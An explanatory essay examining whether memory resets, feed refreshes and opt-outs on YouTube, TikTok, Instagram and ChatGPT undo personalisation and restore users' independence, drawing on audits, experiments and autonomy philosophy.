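# Do memory resets and opt-outs restore a user's independence from AI influence?

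## What would a reset have to undo?

Memory resets and opt-outs let people limit what a digital service keeps about them or does with that information. These services personalise what they show or tell a user, based on data about that user. YouTube does this when it picks videos, Instagram and TikTok when they fill their feeds, and chatbots such as ChatGPT when they adapt their answers. With a reset, the user deletes or sets aside what a system has stored or inferred about them so far, for example by clearing a history or refreshing a feed. With an opt-out, the user tells the system to stop collecting data about them, or to stop using it, from then on.

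People use these controls for several reasons, most obviously privacy. Some also hope to escape the system's influence, and to see and choose again as they would have if it had never been personalized to them. Companies encourage this hope a little. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024), for example, offered the new control to anyone who wanted "a fresh start".

Suppose a woman has spent her evenings on YouTube for two years, asks a chatbot for advice most days and shops online. She then clears her video history, turns off the chatbot's memory (the information it keeps between conversations, either as saved facts or by consulting past chats) and sets her browser to block cookies, the small files that websites and advertisers use to recognise a returning browser. If these controls work as advertised, several companies now treat her more like a stranger. But she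 still has the tastes, opinions and habits she had before, and she would have developed only some of them without these systems. We therefore need to find out both whether the systems have stopped treating her according to her past and whether she has gone back to what she would have thought, chosen or been able to do if she had never used them.

### What each control acts on

YouTube stops basing recommendations on videos once a user deletes them from the watch history, according to Google's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off*. A separate setting turns the history off, so that YouTube doesn't record the videos a user watches while it is off. A user who does both, leaving YouTube without any significant history, no longer gets homepage recommendations.

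On Instagram and TikTok, a reset starts the feed afresh but keeps it running. Instagram's reset clears recommended content from Explore, Reels and Feed. Meta says recommendations then personalise again based on what the user interacts with. Users still follow the same accounts unless they choose to unfollow some. *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start* (MacRumors, 2024) reports that the app also invites users to review their advertising topics. TikTok said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that its reset shows people their main feed "as if they just signed up for TikTok".

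ChatGPT's memory is more complicated to reset. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and if the user turns it on again, the system may build new memories from those chats. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a fact that ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the saved fact does not delete the chat. To remove one piece of information, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat, and any copy in uploaded files or connected apps such as Gmail. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring a matter up but deletes none of the sources. Temporary chats create no memories, but they can still use existing ones to personalise answers unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

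Some feeds work without a profile from the start. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling roughly means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. A familiar example of such an option is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, whereas an algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by predicted interest. Choosing the option without profiling stops the recommender from using the profile, but the wording of Article 38 does not require the platform to delete it. In its guidelines, the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, also limits the personal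 data that a platform may keep collecting and processing while the option is active, and says that platforms should not nudge users back towards profiling.

An ad opt-out is an instruction to one or more companies to stop using a person's data to choose adverts, or to stop passing it on, and it works only if they comply. Blocking cookies works without their cooperation, because the browser doesn't store or return the identifier, but it prevents only that one way of recognising the person. An advertiser may still have the record it built up earlier, and a person who signs in to a shop with an email address has identified herself by other means.

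### Three sources of influence

These controls all act on stored data or its use, but a system also influences someone through the changes it has already made in them. A viewer who has picked up a taste for long political monologues keeps that taste on any platform, including one that has no data about her.

A reset would also have to undo the system's default behaviour towards all users, such as a feed's ranking rules or a chatbot's usual tone and opinions. Part of this behaviour comes from other people's data. TikTok takes into account what similar users have been watching, which Mozilla identifies as collaborative filtering. TikTok's user leaflet, *Control your scroll*, lists the same signal alongside likes and watch time. After a refresh, a few minutes of viewing may be enough to match someone with similar viewers whose histories are intact. Chatbots can also learn from users' data during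 training. OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models when "Improve the model for everyone" is on, a setting separate from memory. Deleting a memory does not remove what a model has already learned from a conversation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes weaknesses in decision-making that are specific to a person from those that nearly everyone shares. A system has to learn about a personal weakness, such as a particular anxiety or a shortage of money this month, before it can exploit it, and a reset can remove that knowledge. But a designer needs no data about any particular person to design a system in advance to exploit shared weaknesses, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first number one sees.

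### A simple model

Let Y stand for whatever outcome matters: an opinion, a purchase, a test score. It depends on the state of the system, S, meaning what it has stored or inferred about the user, and on the state of the person, P, meaning her beliefs, habits, tastes and skills. Without exposure the pair is (S₀, P₀). Use changes both, because the system learns about the user while the user takes in what it shows her, and the pair becomes (S₁, P₁). A perfect reset puts the system back and does nothing to the person, which gives (S₀, P₁). The whole effect of the exposure then splits in two:

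Y(S₁, P₁) − Y(S₀, P₀) = [Y(S₁, P₁) − Y(S₀, P₁)] + [Y(S₀, P₁) − Y(S₀, P₀)]

The perfect reset removes the first bracket and leaves the second. The second bracket is a residual effect, a difference in the person's beliefs, habits, choices or skills that outlasts the influence that produced it. Both terms of the second bracket include the effect of the system's default behaviour, so isolating that effect requires a further case, N, in which the person uses no such system.

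Suppose the woman spent her evenings mostly on fitness videos, and let Y be her monthly spending on food supplements, in euros. All six figures in the table are invented.

| | Her without the two years of exposure (P₀) | Her after it (P₁) |
|---|---|---|
| No feed at all (N) | 10 | 30 |
| A feed with nothing stored about her (S₀) | 15 | 40 |
| A feed with two years of her data (S₁) | 25 | 60 |

She now spends 60 euros. A perfect reset would bring that down to 40. With the same fresh feed but without the two years of earlier use, she would spend 15, so the reset would undo 20 euros of a 45-euro effect and leave 25. Giving up the feed altogether would bring her spending down to 30, which is still 20 more than if she had never used it.

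The figures also show why nobody can assign stored data a fixed share of the influence. Two years of data add 20 euros a month to spending when the feed applies them to the changed woman (60 − 40), but only 10 when it applies them to the unchanged one (25 − 15). In this invented case, exposure has made her more receptive. It could just as easily make a person less receptive. Someone whose habit has become firm may buy the same tubs of powder whatever the feed shows, and a reset would then remove almost none of the influence.

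The system also doesn't stay at S₀. On Monday evening she opens the fresh feed and watches videos that suit her tastes, and the system starts learning from that again. She doesn't have to press anything, because the system can learn from how long she watches. TikTok records viewing time to the millisecond, according to Mozilla. If the feed closed a quarter of the remaining gap each week (another invented figure), her spending would be back at about 54 euros after four weeks, even if the reset itself had worked. The same loop might also work in her favour. A few weeks of blander videos could let an acquired taste fade, so that P drifts towards P₀ before the system has relearned it. Which happens faster would have to be measured, and probably differs between a passing interest and an old habit.

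### Independence and autonomy

Under the model, researchers could define and test independence as how close a person's beliefs, choices or abilities are to those the same person would have now without the exposure. P₀ is therefore the woman as she would be today without that exposure. She would have grown older, made friends and read the news in any case, so comparing the woman today with her diary from two years ago would wrongly attribute those changes to the feed. A claim of independence also has to name its point of comparison, because after the reset in the example she is 25 euros from the version of herself with a fresh feed and 30 from the version with no feed.

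One problem with this standard is that it counts every lasting change as a loss of independence. Someone who learned Portuguese from recommended videos is now very different from who she would otherwise have been, but hardly anyone would say that made her less free.

Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have mostly wanted a standard that the supplement buyer can meet. Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) holds that people are autonomous when they reflect critically on their motives and identify with them, provided that the process of identification meets certain conditions. He calls this proviso procedural independence. Nothing may have influenced the identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Brainwashing and some kinds of deception would do that, but ordinary upbringing would not, because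 Dworkin does not require people to invent their motives from nothing. A person who cannot do so "can still judge them after the fact". On this view, the supplement buyer may have lost no autonomy if she honestly examines how she acquired the habit and is content to keep it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the objection that if someone has manipulated a person, her reflective judgements about herself may be as tainted as the desires she is judging. Two years of fitness videos might have persuaded the woman to buy supplements and also taught her the idea of health by which she now approves of them. Vice gives the older example of a wife who sincerely dedicates herself to her husband's comfort, never having learned that she could live otherwise. Historical accounts of autonomy, such as John Christman's, respond by considering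 how the person acquired the desire as well as what she thinks of it today. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes a difficulty for these accounts: people sometimes endorse a desire but object to the means that produced it. This is surely a common attitude towards feeds, since someone can be glad to know about a subject and still resent having learned it from two hundred videos she never chose.

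Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They see the basic harm as harm to the decision-making itself, so manipulation does some harm even when it is for the person's own good. On this view, the distance measure doesn't track violations of autonomy. An advert timed for a low mood may lead someone to buy a product that she regrets and returns the next day. The advert wronged her even though it left no lasting effect, and no later reset can undo that wrong. Open persuasion, with reasons she can weigh, may change her for life without wronging her.

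Their critics doubt that manipulation always reduces autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, imagine an app called Breakthrough that prompts its users to examine their goals and drop those that come from convention. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She reflects on these changes and approves of them. They argue that she counts as autonomous on the leading accounts, yet the app seems to have manipulated her. They conclude that manipulation does not by itself show a loss of autonomy, which needs to be tested empirically. Not every reader will agree that Cordula was manipulated, because an app that openly does what its user asked can look more like a coach. The call for testing is sound either way. A study could first measure the distance, then tell people how they came by a belief or habit and ask whether they still want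 it. The distance alone shows how much of a person's present state comes from the exposure. Whether that amounts to a loss depends partly on the person's answer, though the objection about tainted judgement is a reason not to treat that answer as final.

### Two ways of finding out

Researchers mostly study a reset's effect on the system, rather than on the user, through sock-puppet audits, in which they set up artificial accounts, control their behaviour and record what the platform shows them. To test a reset, they might have a set of accounts watch one topic for a week, apply the reset to half of them, and compare the feeds. They also need new accounts with no history as a baseline, because a reset that reduces the topic has only partly succeeded if the feed is still far from a new account's. Two new accounts rarely get identical feeds, so the audit has to allow for that variation. The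 procedure for a chatbot is similar. Researchers give it a fact, delete the fact, and ask questions whose answers would reveal whether it was retained.

In the model's terms, an audit holds P fixed with a script and varies S. Because the script does the same thing before and after the reset, any change must come from the platform. But a scripted account has no opinions or habits, so an audit can show that a feed has returned to S₀ but can't measure P₁. Real users also hesitate, search, follow friends and come back to old interests, so a reset that holds for a simple script may not hold for them.

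A randomised experiment is the better way to measure the human half. Researchers randomly assign people to use a system or do without it, for example an algorithmic feed against a chronological one, or an AI assistant against none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the group without the system provides an estimate of how the others would have turned out without it. To isolate a residual effect, the researchers must then take the system away from the exposed group and test everyone under the same conditions. The remaining gap estimates Y(S₀, P₁) − Y(S₀, P₀), or its counterpart with N in place of S₀ if nobody has the system during the test. An experiment that measures people only while the system is still running combines the model's two brackets.

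These experiments estimate an average effect across a group, while independence is defined for a single person. The average can be zero even when individuals moved in opposite directions. Volunteers have also usually used feeds for years, so the comparison group is seldom strictly P₀. A six-week experiment therefore measures the effect of six more or six fewer weeks of a system on people who had already been exposed to it.

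## Does resetting or correcting a feed remove its personalisation, and for how long?

People send a feed some signals on purpose when they like a video, follow its maker or press "Not interested". They send many more without meaning to, by finishing a clip, playing it twice or swiping it away after a second. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the For You feed, the app's main feed, is simply to use the app and enjoy it.

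*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tested which signals most affect what TikTok recommends. In January and February 2025 the researchers ran pairs of artificial accounts that differed in one respect, such as how long they watched certain videos, and compared the resulting feeds. Watching had the strongest effect, especially when an account watched for longer or more than once. An audit more than three years earlier had found that following had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed in between, but audits of this kind are also rather fragile. Data the team later obtained from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that the recommender had sometimes ignored the accounts' likes and follows, and measuring the difference between two feeds in another way could completely change the finding. All the TikTok results in this section come from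 such audits, and each describes the app as it was at the time.

A user who wants to correct a feed therefore has to undo signals she mostly sent unintentionally, and deleting the record of them may not be enough.

### Why deleting the log may not delete the interest

Suppose a feed keeps one number, between 0 and 1, for a user's interest in fitness. After every video, the system takes nine tenths of the old score and adds one tenth if she has just watched a fitness video to the end. After fifty fitness videos in a row, the score is 0.99. If she then deletes all fifty from her history, the score stays at 0.99, because the system doesn't calculate it from the history. She would have to watch seven videos on other subjects to bring it below 0.5. A second system, which recalculates the score from the history every night, would return it to zero by the next morning. Both systems could offer the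 same delete button, so she couldn't tell from the button which one she was using.

Real feeds are far more complicated, but their designers also have to choose between updating a profile and rebuilding it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a condensed version of someone's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting" or "reality TV". The system checks each proposal against events in that person's history and merges the ones that pass into the existing profile, because rereading the whole history each time would take much more computing power. Deleting old activity can still change the profile, though more slowly, because an interest may expire once it no longer has events to support it.

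Meta also still uses its older ranking models alongside the readable profile, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the profile shows everything these models have learned. Information about a user may therefore be stored in the log, the profile and the parameters of a ranking model, and a control that clears one of them may leave the others unchanged. Outsiders can rarely inspect any of the three, so they usually have to test a control by using it and observing how the feed changes.

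### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Two studies tested this on YouTube in 2022 and reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same button. YouTube has had four years to change its system, so the results may no longer describe how it works, but the disagreement is still instructive.

For Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what the button sent to YouTube: a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history, or, in a placebo group, nothing. According to Mozilla, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected a total of 30,314 videos between December 2021 and June 2022.

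The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and assessed whether the two were too alike. Twenty-four research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the answers for the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs. The removal rate, which is the percentage by which each YouTube control cut these unwanted recommendations compared with the placebo, was 43% for "Don't recommend channel", 29% for removal from the watch history, 12% for "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested".

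These percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged, which Mozilla had mostly picked to cover a wide range of likely similarity. They allow a fair comparison between buttons but don't reliably show how many unwanted videos a person sees. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of pairs across the whole placebo group were too alike. Blocking a channel mostly worked. The rejected video's channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla doubted that users' own later viewing could explain all of the remaining recommendations from blocked channels.

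Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and later, and found that the effect of the buttons did not change significantly over time. The overall rate of similar videos fell as the weeks passed, perhaps because popular subjects changed or because YouTube gives old interests less weight over time. But in December 2021 one volunteer removed from their history a video about a grandmother whose diet of cookie dough had damaged her bones, and three months later YouTube was still recommending medical horror stories with almost the same title. The volunteer may have watched some of them in the meantime, and Mozilla accepts that what people do after a rejection can justify more similar recommendations.

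*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a sock-puppet audit, which uses scripted accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022 each account watched 40 videos from one type of channel: the American political left, the political right, the alt-right, or atheists who criticise religion. It then repeated one corrective action 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video before the account watched the 40 videos, after it watched them, and after the corrective actions.

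Watching videos on a topic raised its share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos then cut that share by an average of 88% across the four topics. In accounts that only reloaded the page, the share rose by about a third. Accounts that used "Not interested" ended up with about 90% fewer recommendations on the topic than those accounts, which is the comparison the removal rate uses.

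| Control | Mozilla: removal rate among volunteers | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other, and several differences between the studies probably contributed.

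The most obvious difference between the two studies is repetition. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over almost seven months, on whatever subjects they disliked. A scripted account could press the button up to 40 times in a few hours, always against the same topic. One press of "Not interested" gives little indication of whether the user dislikes the subject, dislikes the presenter or has already seen the video. Forty presses against forty atheist videos make it much clearer that the subject is the reason. "Don't recommend channel" is clear the first time, which may be why it did about equally well in both studies.

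The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted recommendations on a topic that had just filled a fifth or more of the homepage, so there was a lot to remove. Mozilla looked for recommendations resembling one particular video, wherever on YouTube they appeared, including the column beside a playing video. Its volunteers' feedback had less effect in that column than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there from any control. Before the accounts they assigned to the political left had any history on the topic, 41% of the recommendations beside the test video already came from left-wing channels. Liu and colleagues infer that the video now playing affects that column more than anything the user did earlier. Someone with an empty history who opens one such video will find more beside it, and no reset can prevent that, because YouTube can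 base those recommendations on the open video alone.

Another difference is that the volunteers may well have clicked on the kind of video they had rejected an hour earlier, which a script that rejects atheist videos doesn't do. Each click would have signalled interest in that kind of video again.

Mozilla's extension may also have narrowed the gaps between the study's groups. According to Mozilla, when the extension couldn't send "Not interested", remove a video from the watch history or block a channel, it sent a "Dislike" instead. Some people in the "Not interested" group were therefore testing "Dislike", which would help explain why the two scored almost the same. People can't remove a video they never watched from their watch history, so the 29% for that control may also be too low.

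The history result matters most for anyone considering a reset. Liu and colleagues' accounts deleted the most recent video from their history 40 times, which nearly cleared it. Alt-right videos fell from 20% of the homepage to none, left-wing ones from 30% to none, and right-wing ones from 24% to 4%. All three ended below their level before the accounts had watched anything. So on YouTube in 2022, deleting the history seemed to remove, within hours, most of what the system had inferred from it. The exception was atheist videos, which fell only from 32% to 24%, a drop that could have been chance, and stayed at more than twice their starting level. Each percentage is based on about fifty recommendations, so a single video changes it by two points. The accounts had also watched just 40 videos, and an average run lasted less than six hours. The result may not apply to someone with years of viewing,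 and it doesn't show what the homepage would look like a week later.

### Rejecting a topic on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues also asked the later question, on an app whose feed depends much more on what users watch. They set up accounts to simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, playing every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Over those 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for a new account that skipped everything.

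The researchers then made copies of the trained accounts with identical viewing histories, to compare different responses to the recommendations. In the first test, on cooking, two copies kept watching cooking videos, two began to skip them, and two marked each one "Not interested". Of the 400 recommendations each pair received, 122 (30.5%) were cooking videos for the pair that kept watching, 64 (16%) for the pair that skipped, and 19 (4.75%) for the pair that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from the baseline for fresh accounts, which have no viewing history. So, at least for cooking, a user could return the feed to roughly that baseline without a reset by rejecting about ten videos.

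The main experiment had five runs for each topic. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs and about as well in the other five. For another 200 videos, half of the accounts kept rejecting their topic while their twins switched to watching every video on it to the end. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the twin that switched received significantly more videos on the topic than the one that kept rejecting it.

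| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed while the account watched the topic | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share for a new account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

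Every account to which a rejected topic returned had stopped pressing "Not Interested" and had started watching videos on that topic to the end whenever they appeared. No account in the experiment stopped pressing the button and then just scrolled past the videos, so what happens to users who do that, probably the most common case, remains unknown. News reports made the finding sound worse than it was. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, from the researchers' own university, opens by saying that rejected topics may return within minutes after users stop pressing the button, and mentions only further down that the accounts had resumed watching. Ammon News' *TikTok's "Not Interested" buttons fails you in merely a few minutes* says the flagged videos returned quickly once the accounts stopped pressing it.

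A relapse may not always be a failure of the control. If someone marks cooking videos "Not interested" on Sunday and watches nine of them on Monday, bringing cooking back arguably reflects their latest wishes. For a person trying to stop betting, the same responsiveness is dangerous, because watching betting videos on one weak evening would undo many evenings of avoiding them. Kaplan and colleagues chose the word "relapse" with such users in mind, and they found it notable that skipping alone had not kept betting videos away in two of five runs. Betting still relapsed less often than the other topics, possibly because TikTok restricts gambling content or because the app has less of it.

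In ten of the fifteen runs, an account that had used "Not interested" went back to watching and did not measurably relapse. TikTok may give the button lasting weight. It may also be that an account that has reduced a topic to a few videos in a hundred gets few chances to watch one, so it can hardly send the signal that would bring the topic back. The statistical test was also strict enough that, with 200 videos each, an account that received twelve cooking videos to its twin's four would not have counted as relapsing. The figures are better evidence that "Not interested" works for longer than skipping (five relapses against eleven) than that its effect is permanent.

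Each of these scripted accounts had one interest and nothing to replace it with. A real user who rejects fitness videos will find and watch something else she likes, which may push fitness out faster than the scripts did. She will also be less consistent than the scripts. Kaplan and colleagues expect real users to see different rates, and they don't treat their results as refuting people who say the button did nothing for them.

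### Editing the profile itself

Skipping and rejecting change a profile only indirectly. Meta's CLEAR system stores interests in plain words, so it can show them to users. On Instagram, people can open a list called Your Algorithm, add missing interests and remove unwanted ones. The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them precedence, so the next automatic update does not reverse them. This addresses the problem of the running score, because a removed interest stays removed even if the old viewing behind it is still in the log.

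Users can see only part of the profile that shapes their feed. Instagram shows a ranked selection from the larger set of interests it uses, and its ranking models have also learned things that don't appear in any list. A user who corrects every interest she can see may therefore leave other influences on her feed unchanged.

The interests that users can see are mostly accurate. When Guo and colleagues had 393 users rate 7,261 displayed interests, the users called about 88.5% accurate. They were also asked why they rejected the others. In 41% of the rejections, the user had viewed such content without being interested in it. In 29% the interest had been a passing one, and in 21% the user reported no personal interest. The first group arises because people watch some videos to the end, such as those of road accidents, quarrels or bad recipes, without being interested in the subject, and a system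 that learns from watch time will count some of this viewing as a preference.

Correcting a profile should do the most lasting good when it fixes these mistakes. If the system is wrong about a person, meaning that S has drifted away from P in the earlier model, removing the mistaken interest brings the feed closer to her, and she has no particular reason to train it back. When S and P agree, the correction wears off because she keeps sending the same signals. Someone who has acquired a real appetite for fitness videos from two years of watching them belongs to the second case, and she is also the person with the most reason to want her independence back.

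Guo and colleagues tested a way to make removing an interest on Instagram more effective. Instagram already filtered out videos that belonged to a suppressed interest. For a randomly chosen group of users, they added a step that also pushed down similar videos among the ordinary recommendations. With the added step, the share of suppressed interests that still turned up in the feed was 11.8% lower on the same day, 21.8% lower after a week, 15.3% lower after two weeks and 24.0% lower after four.

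The paper reports all of these as relative figures and gives no absolute rate of return. If 40% of suppressed interests had come back the same day under the old filter, about 35% would have done so under the new one. If the old figure was 5%, the new one would be 4.4%. Both cases fit the published result, though far fewer suppressed interests would return in the second. The comparison is also between two versions of the filter, so it doesn't show how much either version achieves over having none. The paper does give an absolute figure for added interests. When users declared new interests, an average of 79.6% of them produced a matching video later the same day, so Meta has shown that people can ask Instagram for more of something and quickly get it. Outsiders know less about suppressed interests, only that the filter has improved and that some of these interests still come back, even after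 four weeks.

### Starting the whole feed again

The full resets on TikTok and Instagram go further than any single correction. TikTok's refresh promises a new user's feed but keeps followed accounts and existing settings, such as keyword filters, according to Grover and Wang, the two TikTok executives who announced it. TikTok tells users that the new feed will start with popular videos and that the refresh cannot be undone, according to Dave's Computer Tips, a consumer advice site. On the same screen, TikTok adds that further activity will also personalise adverts again, where relevant.

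Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, told Mozilla that refreshing a TikTok feed removes no data from the company's servers. He said the feed shows new subjects for a while and later returns to the old ones, because TikTok still has the earlier preferences and can combine them with the new ones. Romano has studied TikTok for years, but he was speaking in an interview and cited no test of the refresh button. He advised anyone who wants a true fresh start to open a new account.

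Instagram's reset does not delete a user's data from the app either, according to Fortune (2024). The button seems to clear the recommendations while the company keeps at least some of the underlying data. Both companies could be accurately describing what users see on the first day while keeping everything they would need to restore the old feed.

No published audit appears to have tested either reset. Kaplan and colleagues list the refresh among TikTok's controls but did not try it, and Mosnar and colleagues, in a 2025 survey of earlier work, reported that there were no audits of Instagram. The gap is strange because the experiment would cost less than several that researchers have already done. Until someone runs it, the best available guide to how long a refresh lasts is how quickly TikTok personalises a new account's feed. If the refresh does exactly what TikTok promises, a refreshed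 feed should become personalised again at the same speed.

### How fast the old feed could return

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly TikTok personalises a new account's feed. They gave new accounts an interest in gaming, food or both. Whenever a matching video came up, the account watched it again, liked it and followed its creator. The share of matching videos began to rise sharply after an average of about 66 videos for gaming, 93 for both interests and 140 for food. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food made up 52% of the food accounts' feeds.

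At an assumed twenty seconds a video, 66 videos take 22 minutes and 140 take about three quarters of an hour. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) put the average user's time on the app at around an hour a day in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. A refreshed feed could begin to resemble the old one the same day. In the earlier invented example, the feed closed a quarter of the remaining gap each week, which now looks much too slow for TikTok. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, fitness videos, the supplement buyer's old favourites, went from 1.5% of a new account's feed to 38% within a single stretch of 200 videos, though those accounts had searched for the topic first.

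Relearning could be slower for people than for these scripts, because hardly anyone likes every gaming video they see and follows everyone who makes one, so a person's signals are weaker. It could also be faster, because a person who refreshes her feed still follows the same accounts. TikTok's leaflet for users indicates that the system draws on that list, which would give it information it lacks for a new account.

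How strongly a feed personalises also depends heavily on the topic. Pecher and colleagues trained each account on one contested topic by having it watch 25 videos found through search, then ran it on the feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. The accounts watched any video that matched their topic and stance, as well as any cooking videos that came up. The eight accounts trained on American politics received 5,117 political videos between them. Those trained on the flat earth received 735 videos on their topic, those trained on vaccines 126, and those trained on climate change six. Cooking videos filled much of the remaining space. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok holds back topics associated with misinformation, because vaccine hashtags are about as widely used as political ones and so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference.

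The effect of a refresh would thus probably last a day or so for someone interested in American politics. It might last much longer for someone who had got into videos that deny climate change, as long as they didn't go looking for more. A refresh could be almost useless or quite effective, depending on what the platform tends to show everybody.

After a refresh, the feed might not return to the same mixture of interests. Baumann and colleagues ran accounts that responded to gaming and food in exactly the same way, and estimated that the feed settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food. When Pecher and colleagues trained accounts equally on cooking and a contested topic, cooking took over the feed almost completely. A person who refreshes her feed and watches as before may end up with more of whichever interest is easiest for TikTok to serve. That change would last, and some people would welcome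 it, but it would not bring them back to what they would have watched without the app.

An audit of the refresh would also have to run for longer than a day or two. At the end of the third and sixth days, the share of relevant videos shown to the politics accounts suddenly fell to about 20% for a while before recovering. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as periods in which the system tries out other subjects. A user who had pressed "refresh" just before a dip could have mistaken it for an effect of the button.

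To test Romano's claim, the most useful comparison would be between two groups of accounts trained on gaming, one of which is then refreshed, and a third group of new accounts. If the refreshed feeds look like the new ones on the first day, TikTok has kept its promise as worded. The refreshed and new accounts should then watch gaming videos, following identical scripts. New accounts need to watch about 66 videos on a topic before it becomes much more common in their feeds. If the refreshed accounts need only 20, TikTok is still using what it learned before the refresh, even if their feeds looked new on the first day. If gaming videos return to the feeds of refreshed accounts that skip every one, the refresh only suspended the old profile, as Romano describes.

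## Does a chatbot forget when its memory is deleted or switched off?

Outsiders have to infer what a feed has kept about someone from the videos it shows. A user can ask a chatbot what it remembers about her and tell it to forget, but its reply isn't a reliable list of what it has stored. A chatbot draws on several stores of information, each with its own controls, and emptying one can leave the same fact in another.

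### Where a chatbot keeps information

The language model inside a chatbot doesn't learn during a conversation, because its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same whatever the user types. It can refer to something the user wrote ten minutes ago only because the chatbot resends the earlier messages with each new one. The text the model receives before each reply is called its context. If a fact carries over from one conversation to the next, the chatbot must have stored it outside the model and copied it into the context.

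OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three such stores in ChatGPT. Saved memories, which date from April 2024, are short notes that ChatGPT writes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well, and introduced "dreaming", a background process that reads across many conversations and compiles a summary of the user. A more capable version of dreaming, released in 2026, updates the summary as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore in July is later recorded as a trip the user has taken.

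A single remark can end up in the chat, in a saved memory and in the summary. If a woman mentions a bad knee while asking about running shoes, all three may include it, and the summary may have merged it with other things she said about her health. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may also add remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to a web search.

OpenAI also keeps records for purposes other than personalisation. It may hold logs of deleted memories for safety and debugging. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes another kind of record, the safety summary. A separate model writes short factual notes when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation if a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited but unspecified time. ChatGPT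 can use them even if the user has switched everything off, though there is a good case for this exception.

### Who decides what to save

ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to research. The records of 65 of them contained 2,050 saved memories. Only 84 of these (4%) followed a message in which the user seemed to ask ChatGPT to remember or forget something.

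The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". This method would miss requests worded differently, and the phrases they list are English, although most of the participants lived in continental Europe. The true share of requests may therefore be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

The researchers used a language model to label the memories. It classified 28% as containing personal data as European law defines it, and 7% as containing data from the specially protected categories, mostly about health. About a third of participants had health information in memory, even though OpenAI's policy was not to save it unless the user asked. The model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average, so these figures are approximate. Its labels were more reliable for psychological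 content, which it found in 52% of memories. Most of this content concerned what people wanted or planned to do. One entry recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions.

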